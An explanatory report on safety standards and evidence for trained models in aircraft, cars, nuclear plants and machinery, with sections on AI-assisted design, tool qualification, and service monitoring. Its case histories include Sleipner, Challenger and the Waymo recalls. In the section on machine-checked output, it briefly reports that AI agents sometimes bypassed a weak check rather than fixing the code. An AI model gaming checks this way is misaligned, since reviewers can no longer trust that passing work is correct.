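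This partly answers the question of whether a model should have a failure probability. The draft applies random failures to the hardware that runs the model but, unlike Pai, not to the model itself. The aircraft's safety assessment still has to account for the permitted mistakes, since pilots will miss a warning if the model makes one of them, even though the model counts as "correct". Under either approach, engineers have to derive the threshold from the hazard and measure whether the model meets it.

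### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A camera system that works as designed may still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. For dangers like this, which come from an inadequate specification or limited performance, carmakers use ISO 21448, published in 2022. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards with simulation and road tests, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

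An annex discusses machine learning, but ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers the subject much more fully. It addresses safety requirements for AI, data, testing and monitoring in service, and has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must later replace or withdraw.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment. Its drafters warned that conforming to it does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because conformance depends on how thorough the argument is.

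None of these documents limits how critical a trained model's task may be. In aviation, by contrast, the draft guideline excludes any model that could cause a fatal accident by itself, as a self-driving car's perception model could. The developer has to make up for the lack of a limit with evidence of safety, and Waymo's mileage shows how much evidence about deaths even a well-funded company still needs.

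### Nuclear plants and industrial control

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear use. No AI-specific nuclear standard existed, so they built on existing engineering principles. They advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much the system can do without a person. A model that sorts maintenance records needs little beyond normal checks. If a model could stop a reactor from shutting down, the reactor needs protection that works independently of the model.

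The paper does not approve any particular use or set a numerical limit. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), a technical report on AI in instrumentation, control and electrical systems, is also only informative. In Britain, a trained model in a protection system would also have to meet the usual requirement for production excellence, which would be very hard for a network with an undocumented training history.

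In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks, decide whether they need AI at all, test it, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. The guidance is voluntary and mainly about security. An operator could follow all of it and still lack a reliability figure for the model.

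When no suitable standard exists, British safety authorities allow a company to argue from first principles that a system is safe. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a professional body for engineers, recommends a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply fully with the law.

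### European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines the manufacturer can assess compliance itself, but an annex lists products that an independent *notified body* must assess. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

If the warehouse robot's network only steers, while a conventional scanner triggers the brakes, the network does not perform the safety function and this entry should not apply. If the network triggers the brakes and keeps learning in service, the entry clearly applies. The case is harder if the network triggers the brakes but the developers froze it before sale, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading excludes a frozen network because it no longer evolves, while a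 broad reading includes it because its behaviour evolved during training. A manufacturer who adopts the narrow reading should ask the notified body or authority for its view early, because being wrong could stop sales.

The Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space and to let people correct them at any time. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions, and operators keep this data for a year. These duties help investigators after an accident, but they do not establish how often the network misses a person.

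The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require an independent assessment. A separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

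The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It does not set a numerical threshold for accuracy, but developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions, so a buyer can at least compare it with the safety target.

The duties also include human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and the developer must account for their tendency to trust it too much. Meeting this design requirement does not justify presuming that overseers will notice a rare failure. An engineer who wants to count oversight in the error budget should measure how many failures the overseers catch.

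The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains. EU legislators are supposed to take them into account when they write rules for those sectors, which is one reason for EASA's proposal. The Act's application to machinery has been contentious because it overlaps with the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should check in the amended text which law sets the AI requirements for their machine.

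### The documents compared

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it allows for a trained model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | In force until replaced | AI for fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 2 | Justification for departing from the advice |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed in November; publication expected in early 2027 | Class I directly; class II with TS 22440, according to the 2025 draft | Existing rules plus external requirements |
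| TR 5469 | Published in 2024, informative | Classes I and II; no SIL limit | Properties, methods and criteria for three stages |
| TS 22440 | Part 3 at committee draft in April 2026 | The same three uses of AI | Requirements still in development |
| EN 50716 amendment | Draft, with publication planned for 2027 | No relaxation for safety functions | Guidance only |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft 7 in 2025; publication planned for June 2026 | Supervised, frozen models up to DAL C | Controlled development and performance thresholds |
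| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Assistance and human–AI teaming | AI assurance and human factors |
| FAA roadmap and 2026 report | Published, not regulations | No general approval | Agreed with the FAA for each project |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | No fixed ceiling | Scenario analysis and acceptable remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, provisional | No fixed ceiling | Safety argument covering data, model and operation |
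| UL 4600 | Published standard | No fixed ceiling | Safety case and independent assessment |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | Published in 2024, informative | Depends on consequences and autonomy | Existing nuclear safety case |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Published in 2025, voluntary | Advises against safety decisions by language models | Testing, oversight and fail-safes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Self-evolving safety components after independent assessment | Notified body's assessment |
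| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems that meet the duties | Risk management, data, accuracy and oversight |

### Disputes over the new rules

Companies developing automated flight oppose the DAL C limit because the most valuable uses, such as landing without a pilot, are too critical for that level. Using a simple monitor developed to a higher level partly addresses this objection, but it does little for perception, where companies most want to use networks. The limit therefore restricts valuable uses, but raising it would not produce the 30 million hours of evidence required for the next level.

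European machine builders complain that they must meet two overlapping laws while the technical standards are unfinished. Legislators accepted part of this argument when they postponed the AI Act's duties. Consumer and civil-rights groups opposed the delay because people will use high-risk systems without the Act's protection in the meantime. Product-safety law still applies to physical machines, so the gap in protection is smaller for them.

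Safety researchers complain that the documents list what to argue about without establishing how much evidence is enough. UL 4600 is the clearest case. TR 5469 has the same weakness, because the boundary between classes II and III depends on somebody's judgement that the available methods suffice, so two assessors could put the same network in different classes. A universal accuracy figure would be worse, because the acceptable error rate depends on how the system is used. Missing one sign in 5,000 is acceptable for a warning that backs up an attentive pilot but far too frequent for a system that flies without one. Committees could instead require developers to derive a figure from the hazard, as Pai does, and to publish how they tested it.

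In 2019 Henrik Putzer proposed a failure rate for AI, called λAI, for German standards work. It was similar to the hazard rate for hardware, but he did not define it precisely. Like any error frequency, it would mean little without a stated operating domain.

The deepest disagreement is between the committees. TR 5469 assumes that engineers can find adequate methods for some networks that existing standards cannot handle. CENELEC is not confident that anyone can verify a trained model, partly because nobody can tell how much of its internal structure a test has exercised. For a narrow task with a modest target, TR 5469 is more convincing. If a detector overlooks no signs in fifteen thousand representative approaches, that result supports a claim about the detector regardless of what happened inside it. For a railway function at SIL 4, no realistic number of tests would be enough, so CENELEC's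 caution is justified unless there is a way to analyse the network.

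## Using AI and other unproven tools to do the design work

A company that uses no trained models in its warehouse robot's brakes may still have one write the braking program or draft the list of hazards. TR 5469 classifies this use as levels B1 and B2. The model's mistakes can still end up in the robot through the work it produces. Engineers had this problem long before AI, with the programs that calculate forces in large structures.

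### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, into a Norwegian fjord so that they could fit its deck. A wall gave way, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

The base consisted of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular shafts between them. The shafts were open at the top, and their walls had to hold back the full pressure of the sea water inside. The designers calculated the forces with a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and works out how they push on one another. Their model of these walls understated the shear, the force that tries to slide one slice of wall past the next, by 47% according to the research institute SINTEF and by "some 45%" according to NAFEMS, an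 association for engineering simulation. One of NAFEMS's founders had warned in the early 1970s that a "computer-aided catastrophe" was only a matter of time.

A short hand calculation would have exposed the error. Suppose a wall spans 4 m between supports and has 70 m of water on one side. The pressure is about 690 kN per square metre, so the load on each metre of the wall's height is 690 × 4 = 2,760 kN, and each support must carry half of it, 1,380 kN. A program that understated the shear by 47% would give about 730 kN at each support, and an engineer who added the two figures would see that nearly half the load was missing.

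That calculation might not have saved the platform, because the designers' formula for the strength of the wall was wrong too. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the wall failed under about 65 m of water. It had to withstand 70 m, or 105 m with a safety factor of 1.5, and the formula predicted that it would withstand up to 120 m. An engineer who calculated the shear correctly but used this formula could still have approved the wall. Longer stirrups, the bars that reinforce a wall against shear, would have helped whatever the cause. They stopped just below the place where the wall failed. Continuing them upwards would have added about 20 m to the depth the wall could withstand, which was enough for the operation but not for the full safety factor.

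The engineers had a procedure for checking by hand the places the software listed as critical. Because of the two errors, the ends of these walls were not on the list, so the tool's mistake also misdirected the manual checks. The project's formal quality assurance missed the mistake too. For the replacement, the designers went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier and finished before the corrected computer results were available.

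### Tool qualification

Developers following standards for safety software assess whether a tool can insert an error into the product and whether it can hide one already there. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can insert an error if it is faulty. A faulty test program can hide one by reporting a failed test as a pass. *Tool qualification* means showing that a tool is reliable enough for how much the developer intends to depend on it.

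| Standard | Can do neither | Can only hide an error | Can insert an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 (aviation) | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some cases at DAL A and B | TQL-1 at DAL A, down to TQL-4 at DAL D |
| IEC 61508-3 | T1, such as a text editor | T2, such as a test program | T3, such as a compiler |
| ISO 26262, part 8 | TI1 | TI2 | TI2 |

In aviation, the effort of qualifying a tool depends heavily on its tool qualification level (TQL). The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper by a group that uses the guidelines, counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. At TQL-5, the developer doesn't need to know how the tool was built. According to Rapita Systems, a tool that can only hide errors moves up to TQL-4 when the developer also uses its results to skip or reduce some other process.

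ISO 26262 combines the two questions into one rating of tool impact, TI1 or TI2. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains, the developer then rates how likely other measures are to prevent or detect the tool's malfunctions. The two ratings together give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. Even a tool that can insert errors gets level 1 if other measures are very likely to catch them.

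Checking the output therefore matters more than the kind of tool. A program that turns diagrams into source code for a DAL A system has to meet all 76 objectives if nobody compares the code with the diagrams, but none if engineers independently verify all of the code. Most aerospace projects use an unqualified compiler because they test the compiled program anyway.

EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI in a discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without this verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An applicant can expect EASA to start from this position, although the paper is not a rule.

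An independent check of a tool that can leave errors undetected has to cover more than the errors the tool reports. If an AI reviewer reports three faults in a program, confirming that all three are real doesn't show whether it missed others. The Forum for Aeronautical Software accepts a check only if it also confirms the activity that the tool replaced, so somebody has to search the program again.

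| Task given to the AI | How it could cause harm | A check that could make qualification unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Inserts an error | Independent review and tests, or a proof |
| Writing tests | Hides an error by leaving out or misstating a case | Comparing every test with the requirements |
| Calculating loads or strengths | Inserts an error | A hand calculation or an unrelated program |
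| Analysing hazards | Leaves out a hazard, so nobody designs against it | A separate analysis by people who have not seen the AI's |

Qualifying a language model itself looks much harder. Even at TQL-5, the developer has to state what the tool should do and show that it does it, which is difficult when a model may answer the same request differently from one time to the next. Frequent new versions also undermine the evidence, as they do for a service record.

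### How many errors reviewers catch

The best recent measurements come from ordinary software. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort. The best combination of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. Across all the reviews, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

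Two of the three researchers work for a company that uses AI reviewers in its product, and they still conclude that no setting is a strong safeguard. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings of a vague request. The sample deliberately contained many wrong changes, whereas across all 39 agents, stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the changes that had passed the usual tests.

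AI reviewers catch some kinds of error far more reliably than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug per function. An AI reviewer caught every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method, and in all five reviews the AI raised some other point and declared the code correct.

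*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers planted 65 defects in scientific software. Automatic checks stopped 18, and each AI reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the other 47. The reviewers also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 harmless changes, and those that caught the most defects rejected the most harmless changes.

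There is less evidence from safety-critical software. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for the car supplier AUMOVIO and compared its work with 822 functions written by the company's engineers. In C, the best version averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function, fewer than the engineers did. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of higher quality, because their checkers only search for patterns in the text and cannot analyse what the code does. In a two-week trial, nine developers used the checking tool more than the code-writing tool, including on code they had written themselves.

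People may not review AI-written code any more carefully than other code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

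### Working out how many errors are left

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human code in public projects on more than 50 measures and found only small differences. Suppose an AI writes a 5,000-line control program with ten errors per thousand lines (an invented figure), or 50 in all. Suppose also that review misses 40% of errors and testing misses 30%. Multiplying gives 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 errors left.

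As with cracks and redundant programs, multiplying is right only if review and testing miss unrelated errors. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, avoids the problem by giving each fault its own probability of escaping each technique. In the example, half the errors could be simple slips and half misunderstandings of what the robot should do:

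| Kind of error | Number written | Missed by review | Missed by tests | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 25 | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Misunderstandings | 25 | 70% | 50% | 8.75 |
| All | 50 | 40% | 30% | 9 |

The average miss rates are the same as before, but nine errors remain instead of six, and nearly all of them are misunderstandings. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way in both, and the tests will then miss even more errors. Code review by another model has the weakness of correlated errors described in an earlier section.

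The nine errors can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how often the robot will trigger each one. The number of errors also depends on how much code the team accepts. If AI halves the errors per line but the team accepts four times as many lines, twice as many errors go into review, and reviewers have less time for each line.

A team can measure its own miss rates with the test described earlier for crack inspectors, using 29 representative planted errors, with correct code in place of the uncracked specimens. Planted slips would be weak evidence of how often the team misses errors caused by misunderstandings, so the team should take its examples from errors that have escaped review before.

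### Output that a machine can check

When software can check an output, engineers need much less trust in whoever produced it. A type checker can reject any program that adds metres to seconds, provided the programmer has declared them as different types. A formal proof can establish much more, for example that a program never divides by zero or always does what its specification requires. Once a small, trusted program has checked every step of the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

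Philipp (2026, *The Prover Is the Judge*) had AI agents write nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a language designed for proving properties of programs. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that certain run-time errors, such as overflows, could not happen, but for a few parts they showed that the code computed the right function. Philipp estimates from a single comparison that supervising the agents took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the effort of comparable work by hand.

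Some code that passed the proofs still had defects. In a program for encrypted connections, an agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of a key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent one. Published test values revealed that an encoding routine was right for the smallest version of a cipher but wrong for the larger ones. Philipp also found that agents sometimes bypassed a weak check instead of correcting the code, so people still had to review how the checks were set up.

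AI cannot yet prove everything a designer might want. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported that models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one verification language and 27% in another, Lean. By August 2026, the best agent in *Vero* (2026) had fully written and proved 27 of 43 whole software projects in Lean. The failure rates here are not error rates in the usual sense, because when an agent fails to find a proof, the developer knows that the work is unfinished, whereas a wrong answer from a reviewer looks just like a right one.

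This means that the checker has to be qualified instead of the AI. A developer who drops some tests because of a proof has to qualify either the prover or a small program that checks its results. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents have built such checkers and proved them correct, and concludes that people should now focus on the specifications. For the warehouse robot, a machine can prove that the program brakes whenever the measured distance falls below 3.6 m, but a person still has to judge whether 3.6 m is the right distance and whether the scanner can see a child lying on the floor.

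### AI in hazard analysis

No machine can check a list of hazards for completeness. Chemical plants often use a HAZOP, a study in which a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow.

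The models included GPT-4o and are well behind the current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. The gap between the two measures is still a useful warning that a worksheet can use all the right words and describe accidents that could not happen. A reviewer who skims it will notice the wording before the impossible accidents.

An engineer checking an AI's list of hazards can delete an impossible accident, but nothing in the list shows that a real one is missing. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reading the AI's draft first makes missing hazards harder to think of, because the draft influences which kinds of failure the engineer considers, checking it takes time away from open-ended searching, and the engineer may doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. The same problem arose at Sleipner with a list of critical walls.

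Siddique offers a theory but no experiment. An example shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of using AI. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80% of a robot's hazards and an AI finds 60%. If they work separately and the engineer also finds 80% of the hazards the AI misses, together they find 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 92%. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only half of the hazards it missed, the total is 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%, no more than the engineer would find alone.

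A drop from 80% to 50% is plausible. In the simulated flight task described earlier, the drop was from 97% to 59%, and the same proportional drop would take the engineer from 80% to 49%. The real drop may be smaller because a hazard analysis is slower and more deliberate than a flight task, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The remedy takes little extra work. The engineers finish their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they have left out, or the engineers and the AI work separately and a lead engineer combines the results. Siddique therefore wants assessors to qualify the whole way of working instead of the tool. That seems right for hazard analysis, because the same model could raise the total to 92% or leave it at 80%, depending on whether the engineers do their own analysis before they see its output.

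The tool's records also need attention. In *Who Analyses the Analyser*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) analysed the hazards of an AI hazard-analysis tool and found dangers that a conventional analysis would not raise, such as an unlogged request, two documents produced by different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

### What the engineer who signs must do

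Licensing bodies have so far applied the same rule to AI as to other work, that whoever signs it is responsible for all of it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) recommends that engineers follow a 2025 position statement from NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards. Idaho has not made the statement law. Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions.

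The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that an engineer must oversee all the data that go into the AI and be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. The engineer should also keep the inputs, outputs and calculations as evidence of having been in charge throughout, since approving a finished design is not enough.

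The North Carolina rule is sensible for a beam calculation, and an engineer who followed it at Sleipner would have done the sum that exposed the missing load. It suits machine-checked work less well, because an engineer may be unable to reproduce a long proof that an AI found, even though a trusted checker can confirm it in minutes. A better test for such work would be whether the engineer can verify the output independently, which is closer to what EASA and NCEES ask for.

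Elsewhere the principle is the same, but the details are still developing. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's licensing board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), from the American engineers' society NSPE, describes a society working group that was still examining in October 2026 what AI means for an engineer's obligations.

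These rules also don't cover most American programmers who write safety software, because they have no engineering licence. The safety standard and the independent assessor have to provide the same safeguard for their work. An assessor should ask which version of the model produced each document, who checked it, and whether the checker saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

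## Watching the component in service and responding to anomalies

An assessor accepts a part based on evidence about one version of it, used under certain conditions by people who behave in a certain way. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the part's behaviour in service with what the evidence predicted, and needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the part. NASA had plenty of service data before it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger, but it interpreted signs of danger in the data as reassurance.

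### The Space Shuttle's eroded seals

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings were meant to seal the gap between sections of the casing. On several earlier flights, gas had burned away part of a ring or leaked past it. The design did not allow for either, but NASA kept flying, partly because those flights had returned safely.

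Richard Feynman criticises this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. On one earlier flight, the gas had burned a third of the way to the centre of a ring. Engineers had found by experiment that a ring failed only when they cut it all the way to the centre, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

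Nobody knew why the erosion varied between flights and between joints, so nothing ruled out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. NASA's formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to data, and some data points were twice as high as the curve. A ring predicted to lose a third of its radius could therefore lose two-thirds from that scatter alone.

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer looked at past flights and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rockets had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 might be reasonable for mature designs, and slightly under 1 in 100 with special care.

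The Shuttle's 24 earlier flights were too few to show who was right. A vehicle that fails once in 100 flights has a 79% chance of surviving 24, and by the 3/T rule, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in eight. The damaged seals were better evidence, and they supported the engineers. NASA flew 135 missions in total and lost two Shuttles, or about one in 68 flights.

Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its rules for the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule, which followed FAA practice, required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the fuel pump cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. That crack could also have formed earlier, at any time since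 the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The Shuttle's software team did not relax its standards in this way. A separate group, acting as the customer, tested each release. The team treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and there had been only about six.

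The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book about the launch decision in 1996, rejects Feynman's comparison of the flights to Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that flying was safe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty, the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted at the previous one, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*.

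If, as Vaughan argues, people at NASA sincerely believed they were being careful, telling them to be more careful would not have helped. The same pattern preceded the loss of Columbia in 2003. Foam from one part of the fuel tank had come off on a tenth of the flights for which NASA had visual evidence, and engineers had begun to treat this as normal.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as a surprise

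Engineers can write down their limits before the part enters service. They list the events that the safety argument assumes will never happen, or will happen only at a stated rate, and what they will do if one happens more often than assumed. They log near misses as well as accidents, along with the hours of operation or the number of demands. They always compare the results with the original error budget rather than with last year's results. Relaxing a limit should require the same approval as the original design.

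Suppose the safety argument for the warehouse robots allows the steering network to cause one emergency stop per 1,000 hours. Twenty robots run for a total of 2,000 hours a month, so the warehouse should expect two such stops a month. Chance alone will sometimes produce more. If the stops are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of reaching each count:

| Stops in one month | Probability if the rate is within budget | If the rate is twice the budget | If the rate is five times the budget |
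|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 97% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 93% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% | 87% |

(The second column assumes a rate exactly at the budget.)

The engineers might decide to investigate after four stops in a month and to halve the robots' speed after seven. If the stop rate were exactly at the budget, they would investigate needlessly about once every seven months and have a 5% chance of slowing the robots needlessly in a year. If they slowed the robots after six stops instead, that chance would be 18%, because it accumulates over twelve monthly checks.

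Neither limit is good at detecting a rate that has only doubled. For that, the engineers can add a limit on the six-month total, which is normally about 12 stops. If they investigate at 19 or more, they will detect a doubled rate 87% of the time, with a false alarm about 4% of the time. They should also be suspicious of very low counts. Three months without a stop would happen by chance only about once in 400 times, so the log may have stopped recording.

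For more serious events, a single occurrence is often enough to suggest that the component is exceeding its budgeted rate. If the budget allows one collision in a million hours, a component that just meets it has a 0.2% chance of a collision in 2,000 hours.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected possible deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026 and slowed down but did not stop. In response to this single event, Waymo excluded times and places where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding the same day, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Narrowing the operating domain let Waymo reduce the risk immediately, before it had worked out a final remedy.

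### When the inputs change

Counting a trained model's failures can be slow because someone first has to discover that an answer was wrong. Engineers can also monitor the model's inputs, which does not require knowing the right answers. For example, the runway-sign network from the first section makes more mistakes where a low sun is more common, so engineers could track how often a low sun appears in its images.

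An airline can use the time, position and heading to calculate how often the sun is low behind a sign. If the safety argument assumed that this happens on 1% of approaches, the airline should expect about 100 cases in 10,000 approaches, and chance would rarely change that count by more than 20 or 30. A count of 300 would clearly show that conditions had changed. With the same amount of rain as before, the network's error frequency would rise from 2% to 0.25 × 4% + 3% = 4%. The airline could restrict the detector's use in low sun before anyone reported a missed sign.

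This works only for properties that somebody measures. It also cannot detect when the correct answer has changed. If an airport changed the rule about which aircraft may pass a particular sign, the pictures would look the same, but some of the warnings would be wrong. Changes in how people use the component are just as easy to miss, for example if pilots stop looking for signs themselves.

*Out-of-distribution detectors* are designed to flag individual inputs unlike the training data. The simplest tre
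s low confidence in the network's answer as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. Others compare the network's internal values with those produced by the training pictures. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher strangeness score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark for image classifiers, the better detectors of unfamiliar pictures scored about 95% when the pictures were very different from the training data, but only about 80% when they resembled it. Newer detectors may well do better, but unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data are likely to remain harder to detect.

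An AUROC of 95% sounds better than it is. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, and scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread, the results would be:

| False alarms on familiar pictures | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar pictures detected, AUROC 95% | Unfamiliar pictures detected, AUROC 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 75% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 22% | 3% |

Even 36 false alarms an hour would be far too many if each one stopped a vehicle. Stopping only after several alarms in a row would reduce the number of unnecessary stops, but successive pictures often cause the same false alarm. A detector also measures only how unfamiliar a picture is, so it can miss the network's errors on familiar pictures and raise alarms about unfamiliar ones that the network gets right.

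The same weak detector can be much more useful when its scores are averaged over a month. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 independent pictures are unfamiliar and the AUROC is 80%. The average strangeness score would then rise by about 12 times its normal random variation. Engineers would know that conditions had changed, even though the detector could not reliably identify the pictures responsible. The first vehicle to encounter the new conditions would still need a run-time monitor or a backup to protect it.

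### Why a retrained model is a new component

The model itself can also change, and an update that improves one function can damage another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a case in Waymo's cars, which had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

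Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release, although the feature was older, so it would not have shown up in miles driven with the earlier software. Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September 2025, within weeks of the release. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

Waymo's cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks for illegally passing stopped school buses. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so this was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate is misleadingly low because most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally is more useful, and calculating it requires a log of every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those where the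 car behaved correctly.

The update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

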